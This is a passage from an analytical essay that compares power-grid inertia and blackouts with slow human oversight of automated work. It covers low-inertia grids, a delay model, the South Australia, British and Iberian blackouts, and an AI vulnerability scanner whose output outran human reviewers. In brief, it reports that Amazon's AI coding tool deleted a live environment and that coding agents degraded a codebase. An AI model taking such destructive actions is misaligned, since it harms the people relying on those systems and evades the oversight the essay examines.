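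Between 15:30 and 16:00 on 22 April 2026, zero-carbon sources supplied 98.8% of the generation on Britain's transmission network. The previous record was 97.7%, set a year earlier, according to NESO's *Britain's electricity system breaks zero-carbon record, as gas reaches historic low*. NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026) explains that the figure excludes generators on local networks. Solar panels on those networks produced up to 14.8 GW that day, but their output appears only as lower demand.

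The 98.8% zero-carbon figure includes nuclear, hydro and biomass plants, whose heavy rotors provide inertia. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that Britain had until then always kept some power stations, typically gas-fired ones, running for stability. NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Status Report* (2026) put the largest generation loss the grid might face that day at 1,400 MW. With inertia at the 120 GW-s minimum then in force and no other response, such a loss would have cut the frequency to 48.8 Hz in 4.1 seconds. NESO's accounts of the day mention no such loss, so the record is better evidence about normal running than about recovery from a fault.

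Britain's NESO is also buying back some of the inertia that spinning machines provide, along with new fast services. Zhou's *GB grid forming deployments experience* lists contracts for 33.5 GW-s of inertia over three rounds. Five of the projects are grid-forming batteries. Most of the others are synchronous condensers, machines with heavy rotors that turn in step with the grid but generate no electricity.

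### What fast response needs that inertia did not

An ordinary inverter, unlike a rotor, has to measure the frequency before it responds. It can't measure too quickly, because a nearby short circuit can distort the local voltage and look like a fall in frequency across the whole grid. In a Québec trial that used household water heaters, the controls measured every half-cycle and filtered out such local faults, and still responded in under 250 milliseconds. Other equipment waits longer by design. The manufacturer GE recommends that its wind turbines ignore the first 0.2 Hz or so of a fall, to spare their moving parts. In the worked example, where the frequency falls at 0.45 Hz per second, this alone would delay the response by 0.44 seconds, which is most of the time available to make up for the lost inertia.

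The response also depends on settings that people choose. A fixed block of power sized for a large failure can push the frequency too high after a small one. In weak parts of a grid, a very fast response can make an inverter unstable. Engineers have to study these effects in advance and check that equipment in the field behaves as they assumed. A rotor's inertia doesn't depend on software settings, but if thousands of inverters share a wrong setting, they may all fail to respond at the same time.

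A fast response also requires spare power. Unlike a synchronous generator, a solar farm at full output can't supply any more unless it has a battery. Holding power back means selling less electricity, but inertia tends to be lowest when wind and sunshine are plentiful, and operators are often turning wind and solar farms down at those times anyway, which reduces the lost sales.

Finally, somebody must require the response or buy it. Since 2018, American rules have required new plants to have equipment that can respond to changes in frequency, but not to keep power in reserve for it. UKERC points out that renewable plants in Spain could likewise have helped control voltage before the 2025 blackout, but the rules did not require them to. The engineers' argument is sound about what the technology can do, but whether a particular grid benefits depends on what its operator has bought and tested.

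### The same claim about human oversight

Applied to oversight, the argument would be that an automated check takes milliseconds rather than the hours a person's approval takes, so an organisation that replaces approval with automated checks can stay safe with less time to respond. The automatic five-second pause in E-mini trading during the flash crash is perhaps the nearest example, though it did not protect shares outside that market.

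For the claim to hold beyond power grids, automated checks would need a signal nearly as good as grid frequency. A fall in frequency means the grid is short of power, wherever the fault is, and a device at any socket can measure it. A mistaken payment, however, may look exactly like a correct one, so a check can act on it in a millisecond only if someone has already worked out how to tell the two apart.

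The checks would also have to catch enough errors. In the earlier example, a group of coding agents made a codebase unworkable in 25 working days. A check that caught 95% of their errors would extend this to 500 working days, or about two years. Matching the single programmer's ten years would require catching 99%. The check also must not miss the kinds of errors that the agents tend to make.

A faster check helps only if damage builds up gradually or the check comes before the action. When Amazon's coding tool deleted a live environment, a check that ran a millisecond afterwards could have reported the deletion but not prevented it. If an action cannot be undone, the software has to wait for the check to finish before acting, so some delay is unavoidable. Similarly, the Texas grid still needs some inertia for its relays to work.

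Somebody must also keep the means of recovery ready, such as backups, a way to halt the system, and people who can take over. After a fast frequency response, slower plants and operators still have to restore the grid. Similarly, when a program freezes suspicious payments, someone still has to review them, and an organisation that has dismissed its reviewers may have nobody left who can do it.

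## The case that human oversight is not like inertia

The two previous arguments disagree about whether fast automation can replace slow human steps, but both assume that those steps worked somewhat like inertia. A good objection is that a rotor already holds its energy when a fault strikes and releases some of it at once, without detecting anything. A person has to notice the problem, work out what it is, decide what to do and act, and by then the situation has usually changed.

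Milano, Dörfler and colleagues make a similar distinction between rotors and inverters in *Foundations and Challenges of Low-Inertia Systems*. They call a rotor's response "instantaneous and guaranteed". An inverter has to measure a change before acting on it, so it can respond late, malfunction or interact badly with other equipment. By that standard, a human overseer is like an unusually slow inverter. Slow oversight may therefore be a delayed correction rather than a buffer, and a delayed correction can make a system less stable.

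### How a late correction can do harm

In many old showers, water takes perhaps ten seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head. A bather who feels cold water turns up the heat, notices no change and turns it up again. Ten seconds later the water is scalding, so the bather turns it down, again too far. Each adjustment responds to the tap setting from ten seconds earlier, and bigger adjustments make the swings worse.

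Delay can destabilize a power grid. *Time delay effects in the control of synchronous electricity grids* (Böttcher, Otto and colleagues, 2019) simulated continental Europe as two linked areas and raised demand for a second and a half. It delayed only secondary control, the automatic stage that returns the frequency to 50 Hz. The grid settled when there was no delay, but a 2-second delay made the swings in frequency grow. At 4.5 seconds the grid settled again, probably because the correction was most of a full swing late and so pushed in roughly the right direction again. European rules let secondary control work in cycles of 2 to 5 seconds, so delays of this length are realistic.

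Two corrections can also interfere with each other. In du Plooy and colleagues' model, cutting customers' demand normally helps restore the balance. But if the cuts matched the governors' response in timing and size, the two together could amplify the disturbance.

### A model of growth and delay

A single equation is enough to show when delay becomes dangerous. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real grid or organisation:

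M dx/dt = a x(t) − k x(t − d)

- x(t) is the deviation at time t, meaning how far the system is from where it should be, and dx/dt is how fast that deviation is changing.
- a is how strongly the deviation feeds itself, as when one error leads to others.
- k is the strength of the correction.
- d is the delay, so the correction at any moment responds to the deviation as it was d earlier.
- M is how sluggish the whole system is. A larger M slows every change, for better or worse, and plays the part of inertia.

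The correction must be stronger than the growth, so k has to be greater than a. Even then, the deviation dies away only if

d < M arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

where arccos(a/k) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is a/k. The condition follows from a theorem that *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (2014) credits to Hayes. If the deviation does not feed itself, a is zero and the condition becomes kd/M < π/2, the limit given in *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016).

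Suppose that time is in days, a is 1 and k is 2. The limit on the delay is then 0.605 times M.

| | M | k | Delay (d) | Longest tolerable delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow process, human correction | 10 | 2 | 5 days | 6.05 days | Recovers |
| Fast process, automated correction | 1 | 2 | 0.2 days | 0.605 days | Recovers |
| Fast process, human correction | 1 | 2 | 5 days | 0.605 days | Fails |
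| Fast process, weak automated correction | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 days | None | Fails |

In the first row, a deviation that starts at 1 grows to 1.65 before any correction arrives. The correction, with a strength of 2, is enough to reverse the deviation. It overshoots because it is always based on five-day-old information, but each full swing is about a third as large as the one before.

In the second row, automation has made correction 25 times faster and everything else, including the growth of errors, ten times faster. The system is therefore safer than in the first row. The correction delay is a third of the tolerable limit, down from more than four-fifths, and the deviation halves about every eight hours without overshooting.

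In the third row, the process is faster but the correction is still the human one. The deviation grows 148-fold in the five days before the correction arrives, so a correction sized for a deviation of 1 makes almost no difference. In the last row, the correction is fast but too weak, and no reduction in delay would help.

A stronger correction tolerates less delay, so strengthening a late one does not help either. With M at 10, raising k from 2 to 4 lowers the tolerable delay from 6.05 days to 3.4, so the five-day human correction fails. Lowering k to 1.1 raises the limit to 9.4 days. In this model, even the weakest correction cannot tolerate a delay of M/a or more, which is ten days here.

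A real grid is more complicated. In simulations by Böttcher and colleagues, lower inertia widened the range of stable settings. With a delay of 2 seconds, the best settings made disturbances die away nearly three times as fast when the inertia constant was 2 seconds as when it was 6, because lighter rotors keep swinging for less time. A larger M is therefore not always safer, though this does not contradict the usual worry that low inertia lets the frequency drop too far just after a large plant fails. Not every network has one simple limit on delay, either. *Delay master stability of inertial oscillator networks* (2019) proves that there is exactly one critical delay for one type of control, but finds qualitatively different behaviour when the delayed signal is the frequency itself.

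### What a human step contributes

The answer to this dispute therefore depends on what a particular human step was doing. It may have limited how fast changes entered the system (M), supplied the correction (k) or only added delay (d). Removing the step is dangerous in the first two cases unless something else takes over that function, but it is an improvement in the third.

Zechner's slow programmer mostly supplied M, because errors could enter the codebase only as fast as one person could write code. An engineer who notices a faulty change and reverses it supplies k. If that engineer needs a manager's permission to switch off a faulty program, the manager may supply only d.

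Many steps do more than one of these things. An invoice's two-day wait in a tray is a form of M because it holds back a mistaken payment. The wait is also d if the form that would correct a mistaken payment sits in the same tray. Amazon's extra approvals in March 2026 slowed changes that might break its website, but they would also have slowed repairs unless the rules made an exception for emergencies.

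The objection is weaker against approval steps than against interventions. A clerk who rejects a bad payment stops it before the money leaves, so the delay in the model's sense is close to zero even if the clerk takes a week. The objection applies fully to someone who finds the same error in next month's accounts, because the money has already left.

Evidence from grids suggests that M and k can partly substitute for each other. Ulbig and colleagues simulated a power fault in one of two linked areas. When they halved that area's inertia, its frequency moved by more than 0.5 Hz, far enough for many power stations to disconnect. When they kept the inertia low but tripled the damping, a correction that grows with the deviation, the frequency stayed within the limit. They note that fast automatic control can provide this extra damping. The model was small, but the result matches the engineers'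 argument that a faster response can compensate for lost inertia.

### Software flaws in 2026

In computer security, one part of a process has recently become much faster, but the human part has not. AI models have become very good at finding software flaws that attackers could use. Monthly disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026).

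People still do much of the checking and repair. The AI company Anthropic uses its Claude models to search for security flaws in open-source software, which is maintained by small groups of people, often volunteers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers a review of Anthropic's published ledger of results by VulnCheck, a security company. Anthropic had reported thousands of flaws, but the review counted only 217 marked as fixed.

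VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between 8 September and 2 November Anthropic's total findings rose by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, interprets the figures more harshly than they require. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives a wider count of 629 patched flaws. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. Many of the reports were also only weeks old. But even the wider count is just 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported.

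The queue begins before maintainers see anything, at human review, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step". In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), dated 8 October, Anthropic reported that its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. By 2 November there were 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376. In less than four weeks, the models added roughly 9,000 possible flaws while reviewers dealt with a few hundred.

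Anthropic responded by making human review optional. Its *OSS Scanner* service, launched in October, sends reports to projects that sign up as soon as the models produce them. Anthropic acknowledges that human review had kept projects from being overwhelmed by false alarms, but says it also took time. In the model's terms, the reviewers had supplied some M by limiting how many reports reached maintainers, and had added some d to the repair of real flaws.

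Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows what can happen without them. According to VulnCheck, the project had published 34 reports from the scanner. Its maintainers had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed nine. Outside firms had judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic to be valid. Curl is only one project, and the firms count a finding as valid even if the maintainer already knew of it or does not think it worth fixing. But here, removing a slow human step mainly moved the work to people with less time for it. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public since 26 October, because of what the project called an "avalanche" of reports.

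A growing queue would matter most if attackers were exploiting a larger share of the flaws in it, but that share stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck figures that Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The flaws credited to Anthropic look even less dangerous, since VulnCheck counted only two of 442 as exploited. Security researchers at Cisco Talos found that disclosed flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

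These figures are more reassuring about the share of flaws that are exploited than about the total, because if the share stays constant while the number of flaws doubles, the number exploited also doubles. Google's researchers, who count more narrowly, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Defenders also have little time to respond to the flaws that are exploited. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure, according to the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

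The backlog has not led to something worse, perhaps mainly because a is small. Finding a flaw does not create it, and an unrepaired flaw does not usually cause others, so the backlog grows steadily rather than exponentially. Reviewers can also choose what to repair first. Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers were already exploiting one of them. Repairing that one quickly probably did more good than saving a day on each of the others. Correction is slower than the disturbance here, but it does not have to keep up with every flaw.

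### Other differences between rotors and people

Oversight rarely has a measure as clear as grid frequency, or a danger point as definite as the frequency at which load shedding begins. The state of Anthropic's queue depends on whether one counts 217 repairs or 629, and people disagree about how serious the flaws are. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. An organisation might use up most of its time margin without any warning.

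Even on a grid, though, rotors help provide the measurement as well as the time. Milano and colleagues point out that in a grid with no synchronous generators, frequency would no longer show the balance of supply and demand unless engineers designed controls to make it do so. Something similar can happen when people leave a process. Zechner's programmers found a deteriorating codebase unpleasant to work in, which alerted them to the problem. A team that hands the work to agents loses that signal along with the slower pace.

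Inertia also involves no judgement. A rotor slows a recovery in frequency as much as it slows a fall, and it cannot prevent a fault. A person who checks payments can approve the good ones and block the bad ones permanently, not just delay them. But a plausible explanation can deceive a person, and people who approve requests all day may stop reading them, whereas a rotor responds to every fault in the same way. Human oversight can therefore be much better or much worse than inertia, depending on how well people judge.

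Human oversight also differs from inertia in how it responds to a larger workload. The larger the power station that fails, the more power the remaining rotors immediately supply. Reviewers do not speed up to match when more reports arrive, so each new report waits longer. The equation above treats d as fixed, but for people it grows with the queue. A human correction may therefore pass every test at ordinary volumes and fail when automation raises the volume, even though the reviewers are just as careful. A program can develop a queue too, but adding computers is generally easier than finding and training more reviewers.

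The last difference is that the seconds rotors provided went mainly to governors and other automatic equipment, since operators act over minutes or longer. According to Milano and colleagues, the slower stages of control work in much the same way whether inertia is high or low, provided there is enough reserve.

They do also write that inertia gives time to "the controllers and the operator", which makes sense if the operator benefits indirectly. Inertia helps the automatic controls keep the grid running, and people get the minutes they need to act by hand only if those controls succeed. People can also affect the outcome beforehand, as operators in Spain did by switching equipment manually before the 2025 blackout.

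This difference weakens the precedent, because the loss of inertia mostly forced one set of machines to respond faster and took little time from people. It also suggests that removing human steps could do more harm than losing inertia. A two-day approval step gives a colleague time to read the request, ask a question and object, and falling inertia has never taken away that kind of time.

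## What caused three blackouts in grids with less inertia

Investigators have published detailed accounts of blackouts in South Australia in 2016, Great Britain in 2019, and Spain and Portugal in 2025, all on grids where wind and solar had displaced many synchronous generators. If the loss of inertia is a precedent, these accounts should show that faults spread too fast to stop because too few heavy rotors were turning. If faster responses can make up the lost time, the accounts should mostly show responses that were missing, late or badly set. If the real danger is delayed correction, they should show people acting on conditions that had already changed.

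The investigations help explain how these three grids failed, but three cases are too few to show whether low inertia makes blackouts more common. UKERC quotes Bell's estimate that one or two major outages happen somewhere in the world each year, on grids that run on every kind of energy.

### South Australia, 28 September 2016

On the afternoon of the blackout, wind farms supplied 883 of the 1,826 MW South Australia was using. Five gas-fired generators supplied 330 MW, and two links to neighbouring Victoria brought in the other 613 MW. The rotors of the gas generators stored only about 3 GW-s of kinetic energy, but the larger link, the Heywood Interconnector, carried alternating current and so kept South Australia synchronised with the rotors of eastern Australia. The Australian Energy Market Operator's final report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), reconstructs what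 happened next almost second by second.

Shortly after 4.16 pm, tornadoes with winds of 190 to 260 km/h began to damage power lines. Each short circuit made the voltage dip across the state for about a tenth of a second, until automatic equipment isolated the fault. The voltage dipped six times in about a minute and a half.

Engineers design wind turbines to ride through such dips. The control software suspends normal operation and resumes it once the voltage recovers, and every turbine could handle any one of the dips. But most of the turbines also had a setting that limited how many dips they would ride through in two minutes, which reduced strain on the machinery and gave some components time to cool. The limit was two dips at five wind farms and five dips at three others. When the number of dips exceeded these limits, the turbines stopped or cut their output. These eight wind farms and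 a ninth, whose turbines recovered slowly after each dip, lost a total of 456 MW in less than seven seconds.

AEMO did not know the setting existed, because the computer models it had received for these wind farms left it out and no earlier storm had revealed it. AGL, which had wind farms in the area, replied that its turbines had performed as designed and met the required standards. Both statements can be true, because the standards did not cover a rapid series of dips.

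Flow on the Heywood link rose to about 890 MW to make up for the missing wind power. Such a link can carry the most power when the voltage waves at its two ends are a quarter of a cycle apart. South Australia's wave fell further behind than that, so the link could no longer hold the two grids in step. A relay detected this and correctly opened the link about 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm cut its output.

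South Australia was now 966 MW short, more than half of what its customers were using. With 3 GW-s of stored energy, the formula for the rate of change of frequency gives a fall of 8 Hz per second. The actual rate was about 6 Hz per second, roughly 27 times the rate in the worked example with 200 GW-s.

Load shedding in South Australia starts at 49 Hz, and power stations are allowed to disconnect below 47 Hz. At 6 Hz per second, the frequency falls from 49 to 47 Hz in a third of a second. The scheme disconnects customers in blocks, each at its own trigger frequency, and the relay and circuit breaker then take 0.15 to 0.25 seconds to act. A block set to 48 Hz would have had 0.17 seconds before power stations could start disconnecting, enough time for only the fastest equipment. AEMO's simulations suggest that the scheme works reliably up to 3 Hz per second and very rarely above 4. All 850,000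 customers lost power within about half a second of the link opening.

On three earlier occasions, a power station in South Australia suddenly lost output, the Heywood link overloaded and its relay disconnected it. Each time, load shedding kept the grid from collapsing.

| Date | Output lost before separation | Inertia in the state | Peak flow on the link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | 520 MW | 10.7 GW-s | 950 MW | Load shedding worked |
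| March 2004 | 480 MW | 7.6 GW-s | 825 MW | Load shedding worked |
| March 2005 | 465 MW | 11.1 GW-s | 900 MW | Load shedding worked |
| September 2016 | 456 MW | 3.0 GW-s | 890 MW | Blackout |

AEMO calls the lower inertia the key difference, and the formula supports this. With 1999's inertia, the 2016 shortage would have made the frequency fall at about 2.3 Hz per second, slow enough for load shedding to act.

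This is the strongest evidence for the precedent in any of the three blackouts, but it has two weaknesses. The earlier grids had more synchronous generators running, which supported the grid in other ways besides inertia. AEMO also thinks the state would probably have blacked out even if the frequency had fallen slowly. Load shedding at full strength would have left about 800 MW of demand, possibly more than the remaining plants could supply. Faster load shedding after the separation would not have helped either, because cutting so many customers at once would have raised the voltage until generators disconnected to protect themselves.

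There was an earlier and better chance to prevent the blackout, by keeping the wind farms running through the dips. In AEMO's simulations, this kept the link connected even when high winds then shut down another 200 MW of turbines. The owners soon removed the immediate cause with a software change that added no inertia. They raised the limit of two dips to at least six, and the limit of five to twenty. In March 2017 three severe faults struck the same grid within two seconds, and turbines that would probably have stopped under the old settings kept running.

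AEMO also studied a scheme that would detect a sudden overload on the link and cut demand before the link opened. It could work if the whole sequence took about a tenth of a second. This supports the engineers' argument that speed can replace inertia, though the scheme could tolerate very little relay delay.

No one could have intervened in the final seconds, but people had most of the day to prepare. AEMO assessed the weather at 8.30 am, when forecasters expected gusts of up to 120 km/h, and did not reassess it when they raised the forecast to 140 km/h just before 1 pm. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Black System Event Compliance Report* found that AEMO had not taken all reasonable steps to keep itself informed of abnormal conditions. Even so, more attention to the weather might have changed little, because AEMO's staff did not know the crucial fact about the turbines. When AEMO later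 tested what would have happened if it had prepared for the loss of six vulnerable lines, the blackout still occurred.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

The British blackout began with a routine event at 4.52 pm on Friday 9 August 2019, when lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Automatic protection cleared the fault in about 80 milliseconds, but a million customers lost power. National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), by the company that ran the grid before NESO, and *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the regulator Ofgem, trace how this happened. The following losses come from Ofgem's timeline.

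| When | What stopped supplying power | Loss | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Small generators that detected a jump in the voltage wave | About 150 MW | Automatic |
| Within about 1 second | Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm | 737 MW | Automatic |
| Within about 1 second | Steam turbine at Little Barford gas plant | 244 MW | Automatic |
| Soon afterwards | Small generators that detected a rapid fall in frequency | 350–430 MW | Automatic |
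| After about 1 minute | First gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 MW | Automatic |
| When frequency reached 49 Hz | More small generators | About 200 MW | Automatic |
| After about 1.5 minutes | Second gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 MW | Staff, by hand |

The operator had prepared for a loss of 1,000 MW. By the fourth row of the table, the grid had lost about 1,500 MW, but the automatic reserves, including 472 MW of batteries, stopped the frequency from falling further at 49.1 Hz after 25 seconds. The frequency had recovered to 49.2 Hz when the first gas turbine shut down. The frequency then dropped below 48.8 Hz, and load shedding began.

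Inertia played a modest part in this. Many small generators still had protection that disconnected them if the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz per second. The operator knew this and had capped the output of one group of power stations at 969 MW, so that losing the whole group would not cross that limit. By the simple formula, the cap implies about 194 GW-s of stored energy. With that much, the loss of 1,131 MW in the first second would have made the frequency fall at 0.146 Hz per second, just over the limit. With about 226 GW-s, a sixth more, the fall would have stayed within it.

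More inertia might therefore have kept 350 to 430 MW connected. A less sensitive setting would have done the same, and the industry was already changing those settings when the lightning struck. Some generators also seem to have missed earlier deadlines. According to Ofgem, larger units on the local networks should have changed their protection after new rules in 2014, and some that disconnected at 49 Hz may have been using limits that the rules had replaced in 2010. A few generators may also have had manufacturer-set limits in their electronics that the owners did not know about.

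In all, between 1,300 and 1,500 MW of small generation disconnected, quite possibly more than the large plants lost. Each generator had little effect on the grid alone, but many disconnected together because they shared a few settings and reacted to the same signal, as the South Australian turbines had done. After 2016, AEMO proposed treating this as a separate risk, since one feature of a mass-produced turbine could shut down many wind farms at once.

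Investigators disagree about whether the fast responses should have been enough. Ofgem found that providers of the first stage of response, due within 10 seconds, delivered 17% less than they should have, but it did not believe that full delivery would have kept every customer connected. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) used a simulation that closely matched the recorded frequency and concluded that widespread disconnection could have been avoided if more of the response had arrived. The case was clearly close, because if the operator held about 1,000 MW of this response, the missing 17% was 170 MW, and the turbine whose failure led to load shedding had been producing 210 MW.

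Load shedding worked. It cut off about 1.15 million customers, and the frequency was back above 48.8 Hz within 200 milliseconds. But it was wasteful, because the relays disconnected 892 MW of demand and the transmission grid gained only 350 MW. The difference suggests that about 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same moment. The relays also cut off some sites that had contracts to help the grid recover.

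After automatic equipment stopped the collapse, control-room staff called up more generation and brought the frequency back to 50 Hz within five minutes of the lightning. Others made mistakes during the recovery. Two local network companies reconnected customers without waiting for the required instruction, which Ofgem said could have endangered the recovery, and Hornsea's operator began to restart the wind farm without coordinating with the control room.

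The human steps that might have prevented the blackout came before it. Ørsted, the company that runs Hornsea, had seen signs in its simulations that the wind farm's voltage controls performed badly at full capacity. It planned to install a software update on 13 August, four days after the blackout, but had not discussed the problem with the grid operator. The operator's approval process relied heavily on the wind farm's own declaration that it met the rules, with little independent evidence. A longer wait before approval would have helped only if somebody had used the time to test the declaration, or if the wait had happened to last until the update.

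Of the three blackouts, this one best supports the engineers' argument. Fast reserves stopped the first fall in frequency, even though the loss was one and a half times the size planned for, and load shedding stopped the second. The event also confirms their warning that such responses work only if somebody has checked the settings and the delivery. Ofgem found that the operator could not demonstrate a robust way of checking either for the firms it paid to respond.

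### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two people from grids the blackout had not affected. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to excessive voltage, which had never before caused one in Europe.

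Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing net work. A long line that carries little power produces reactive power, which pushes the voltage up, while a heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power. Grids therefore often have high voltages on mild, sunny days, when rooftop solar panels meet local demand and leave the main lines lightly loaded.

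The voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 that morning. Later the grid also developed oscillations, which are repeated swings in power and voltage. French and Spanish operators damped these with measures agreed in advance, but the measures left the lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage. ENTSO-E says the voltage was still within the permitted range. That range was unusually wide, since Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. This left little room between an acceptable voltage and one at which generators would disconnect.

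Three large losses followed:

- At 12:32:57 a transformer disconnected in Granada, taking with it 355 MW of wind and solar power.
- At 12:33:16 solar plants in Badajoz lost 727 MW.
- At 12:33:17 wind and solar plants in five provinces lost another 928 MW.

The Iberian grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe by 12:33:19. Its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected by 12:33:21, which was 24 seconds after the first of the three losses. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the whole cascade at about 90 seconds; some smaller plants had disconnected earlier in the same minute.

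Each loss caused the next by raising the voltage. Many renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. When such a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and pushed other plants past their limits. Small rooftop systems disconnected too, and the panel found that many protection settings either broke the rules or did not suit the grid. Load shedding started in both countries, but it is designed to correct low frequency and could not lower the voltage. It may have raised the voltage further, because disconnecting customers takes more load off the lines.

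#### The equipment that people switched by hand

Spain's grid had shunt reactors to bring down high voltage. These are large coils that lower the voltage around them by absorbing reactive power. Staff at the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, connected and disconnected them by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations because the voltage was at times too low. When the voltage rose again, they started to reconnect them, which helped to steady the grid until 12:32. By then about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was in use. According to ENTSO-E, switching by hand was too slow to connect the rest in time.

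This closely resembles the bather in the shower from the previous section. The operators corrected a low voltage, but then the grid changed and part of their correction made things worse. In that section's equation, the reactors supplied the strength of the correction, k, but the delay, d, was too long once each disconnection had begun to cause others. The staff had 19 seconds between the first large loss and the second. The slow human step offered no protection here, and an automatic switch would probably have done better.

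An automatic switch might still have needed careful design, because one that reacted instantly to every swing could have connected and disconnected the reactors throughout the oscillations. The panel found no single root cause, so it did not claim that the missing 42% would have prevented the blackout by itself. It found that some plants could change their output almost instantly, which moved the voltage just as abruptly, while part of the voltage control was still manual. The third row of the earlier table shows the same failed combination of a fast process and human correction.

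The official rules for classifying incidents were also too slow for events that fast. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL* (2026), a section of the final report reproduced on a Spanish legal blog, records that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds. This did not count as a voltage violation because the threshold was 30 seconds.

#### Why more inertia would not have helped

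UKERC quotes the panel's conclusion that the grid would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe "even with significantly higher inertia values". The panel identified ineffective voltage control as the key problem.

This result is physically plausible because generators were disconnecting due to high voltage, and the energy stored in a rotor does not lower voltage. The lines to France also had the same kind of limit as the Heywood link. As Spanish plants disconnected, the flow on those lines swung from export to maximum import, according to Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank. Once the shortage exceeds what the lines can carry, the two grids start to fall out of step. Heavier rotors slow this process but do not raise the limit, so they help only if something else can end the shortage in the extra time, and in Spain the shortage was growing.

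Extra synchronous generators could still have helped, because they provide voltage control as well as inertia, but only if that control worked. Agora Energiewende reports that several conventional power stations failed to provide the voltage control expected of them that day. Spain's rules required these plants to follow a reactive-power target at least 75% of the time, but did not specify how they should respond to rapid changes, and owners faced no penalty for missing the target. Unlike inertia, which comes with the rotor, voltage control depends on how the owner has set up the plant and whether anybody checks.

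Red Eléctrica had noticed before the blackout that the rules did not require renewable plants to control voltage, and UKERC says it was waiting for regulators to approve a change. The approval process may have improved the new rule, but meanwhile it left a known fault in place.

PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. That is a fair description of what the technology can do, but it slightly oversimplifies the blackout, because connecting so many renewable plants without requiring them to control voltage contributed to it.

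The Spanish blackout therefore gives little support to the narrow form of the precedent, that lost inertia leaves too little time for people to respond. It gives more support to the view that slow human steps can be harmful delays. It also gives some support to the engineers, since ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* notes that the recommended remedies use technology already available.

### What else the old power stations supplied

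The blackouts suggest that synchronous generators had supplied several services that keep a grid safe, and that a grid can run short of each one separately. The argument for the precedent treats safety as one thing that disappears with the old component. AEMO lists four such services: inertia, frequency control, voltage control and system strength. System strength is roughly how firmly a grid holds its voltage when something disturbs it. The effects of a fault spread further in a weak grid. In 2016 a fault north of Adelaide put turbines near Mount Gambier, in the far south-east of South Australia, into ride-through mode. AEMO calculated that if the state were cut off with few synchronous generators running, more than a tenth of the protection on its transmission lines might act wrongly or fail to act.

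Synchronous generators also tend to keep running through a brief fault because of their physical mass, while wind turbines rely on software to do so. Synchronous generators can still shut down during a fault. The steam turbine at Little Barford did so because its three speed sensors disagreed. But a grid that replaces synchronous generators depends on many more settings that somebody has to write down, share with the operator and test.

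People were often watching something other than what failed. In South Australia, the operator was monitoring whether high winds would shut down turbines, but the limit on voltage dips shut them down instead. In Britain, the operator had calculated how fast the frequency would fall after the largest single loss, but several losses happened together. In Spain, much of the public argument afterwards was about inertia, although the panel found that voltage control had failed. Inertia may get so much attention partly because it is relatively easy to express as one number.

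The same could happen when an organisation removes an approval step. Suppose a company replaces a clerk who takes two days to approve each payment with software that checks the amount and then waits two days. The company would have kept the part of the clerk's work that is easiest to measure. But the clerk may also have known that a supplier never changes its bank details in August, or have phoned the department that placed an unusual order. The company might not discover that it had lost these checks until a fraudulent invoice passed the software's check.

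Clerks in different offices have different habits, so a false invoice that deceives one may not deceive another. But if the company installs the same automated check in every office, a false invoice that gets past one copy will get past every copy, much as the turbines at five wind farms all reached their limit on the third dip.

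## How well people and automated checks catch errors

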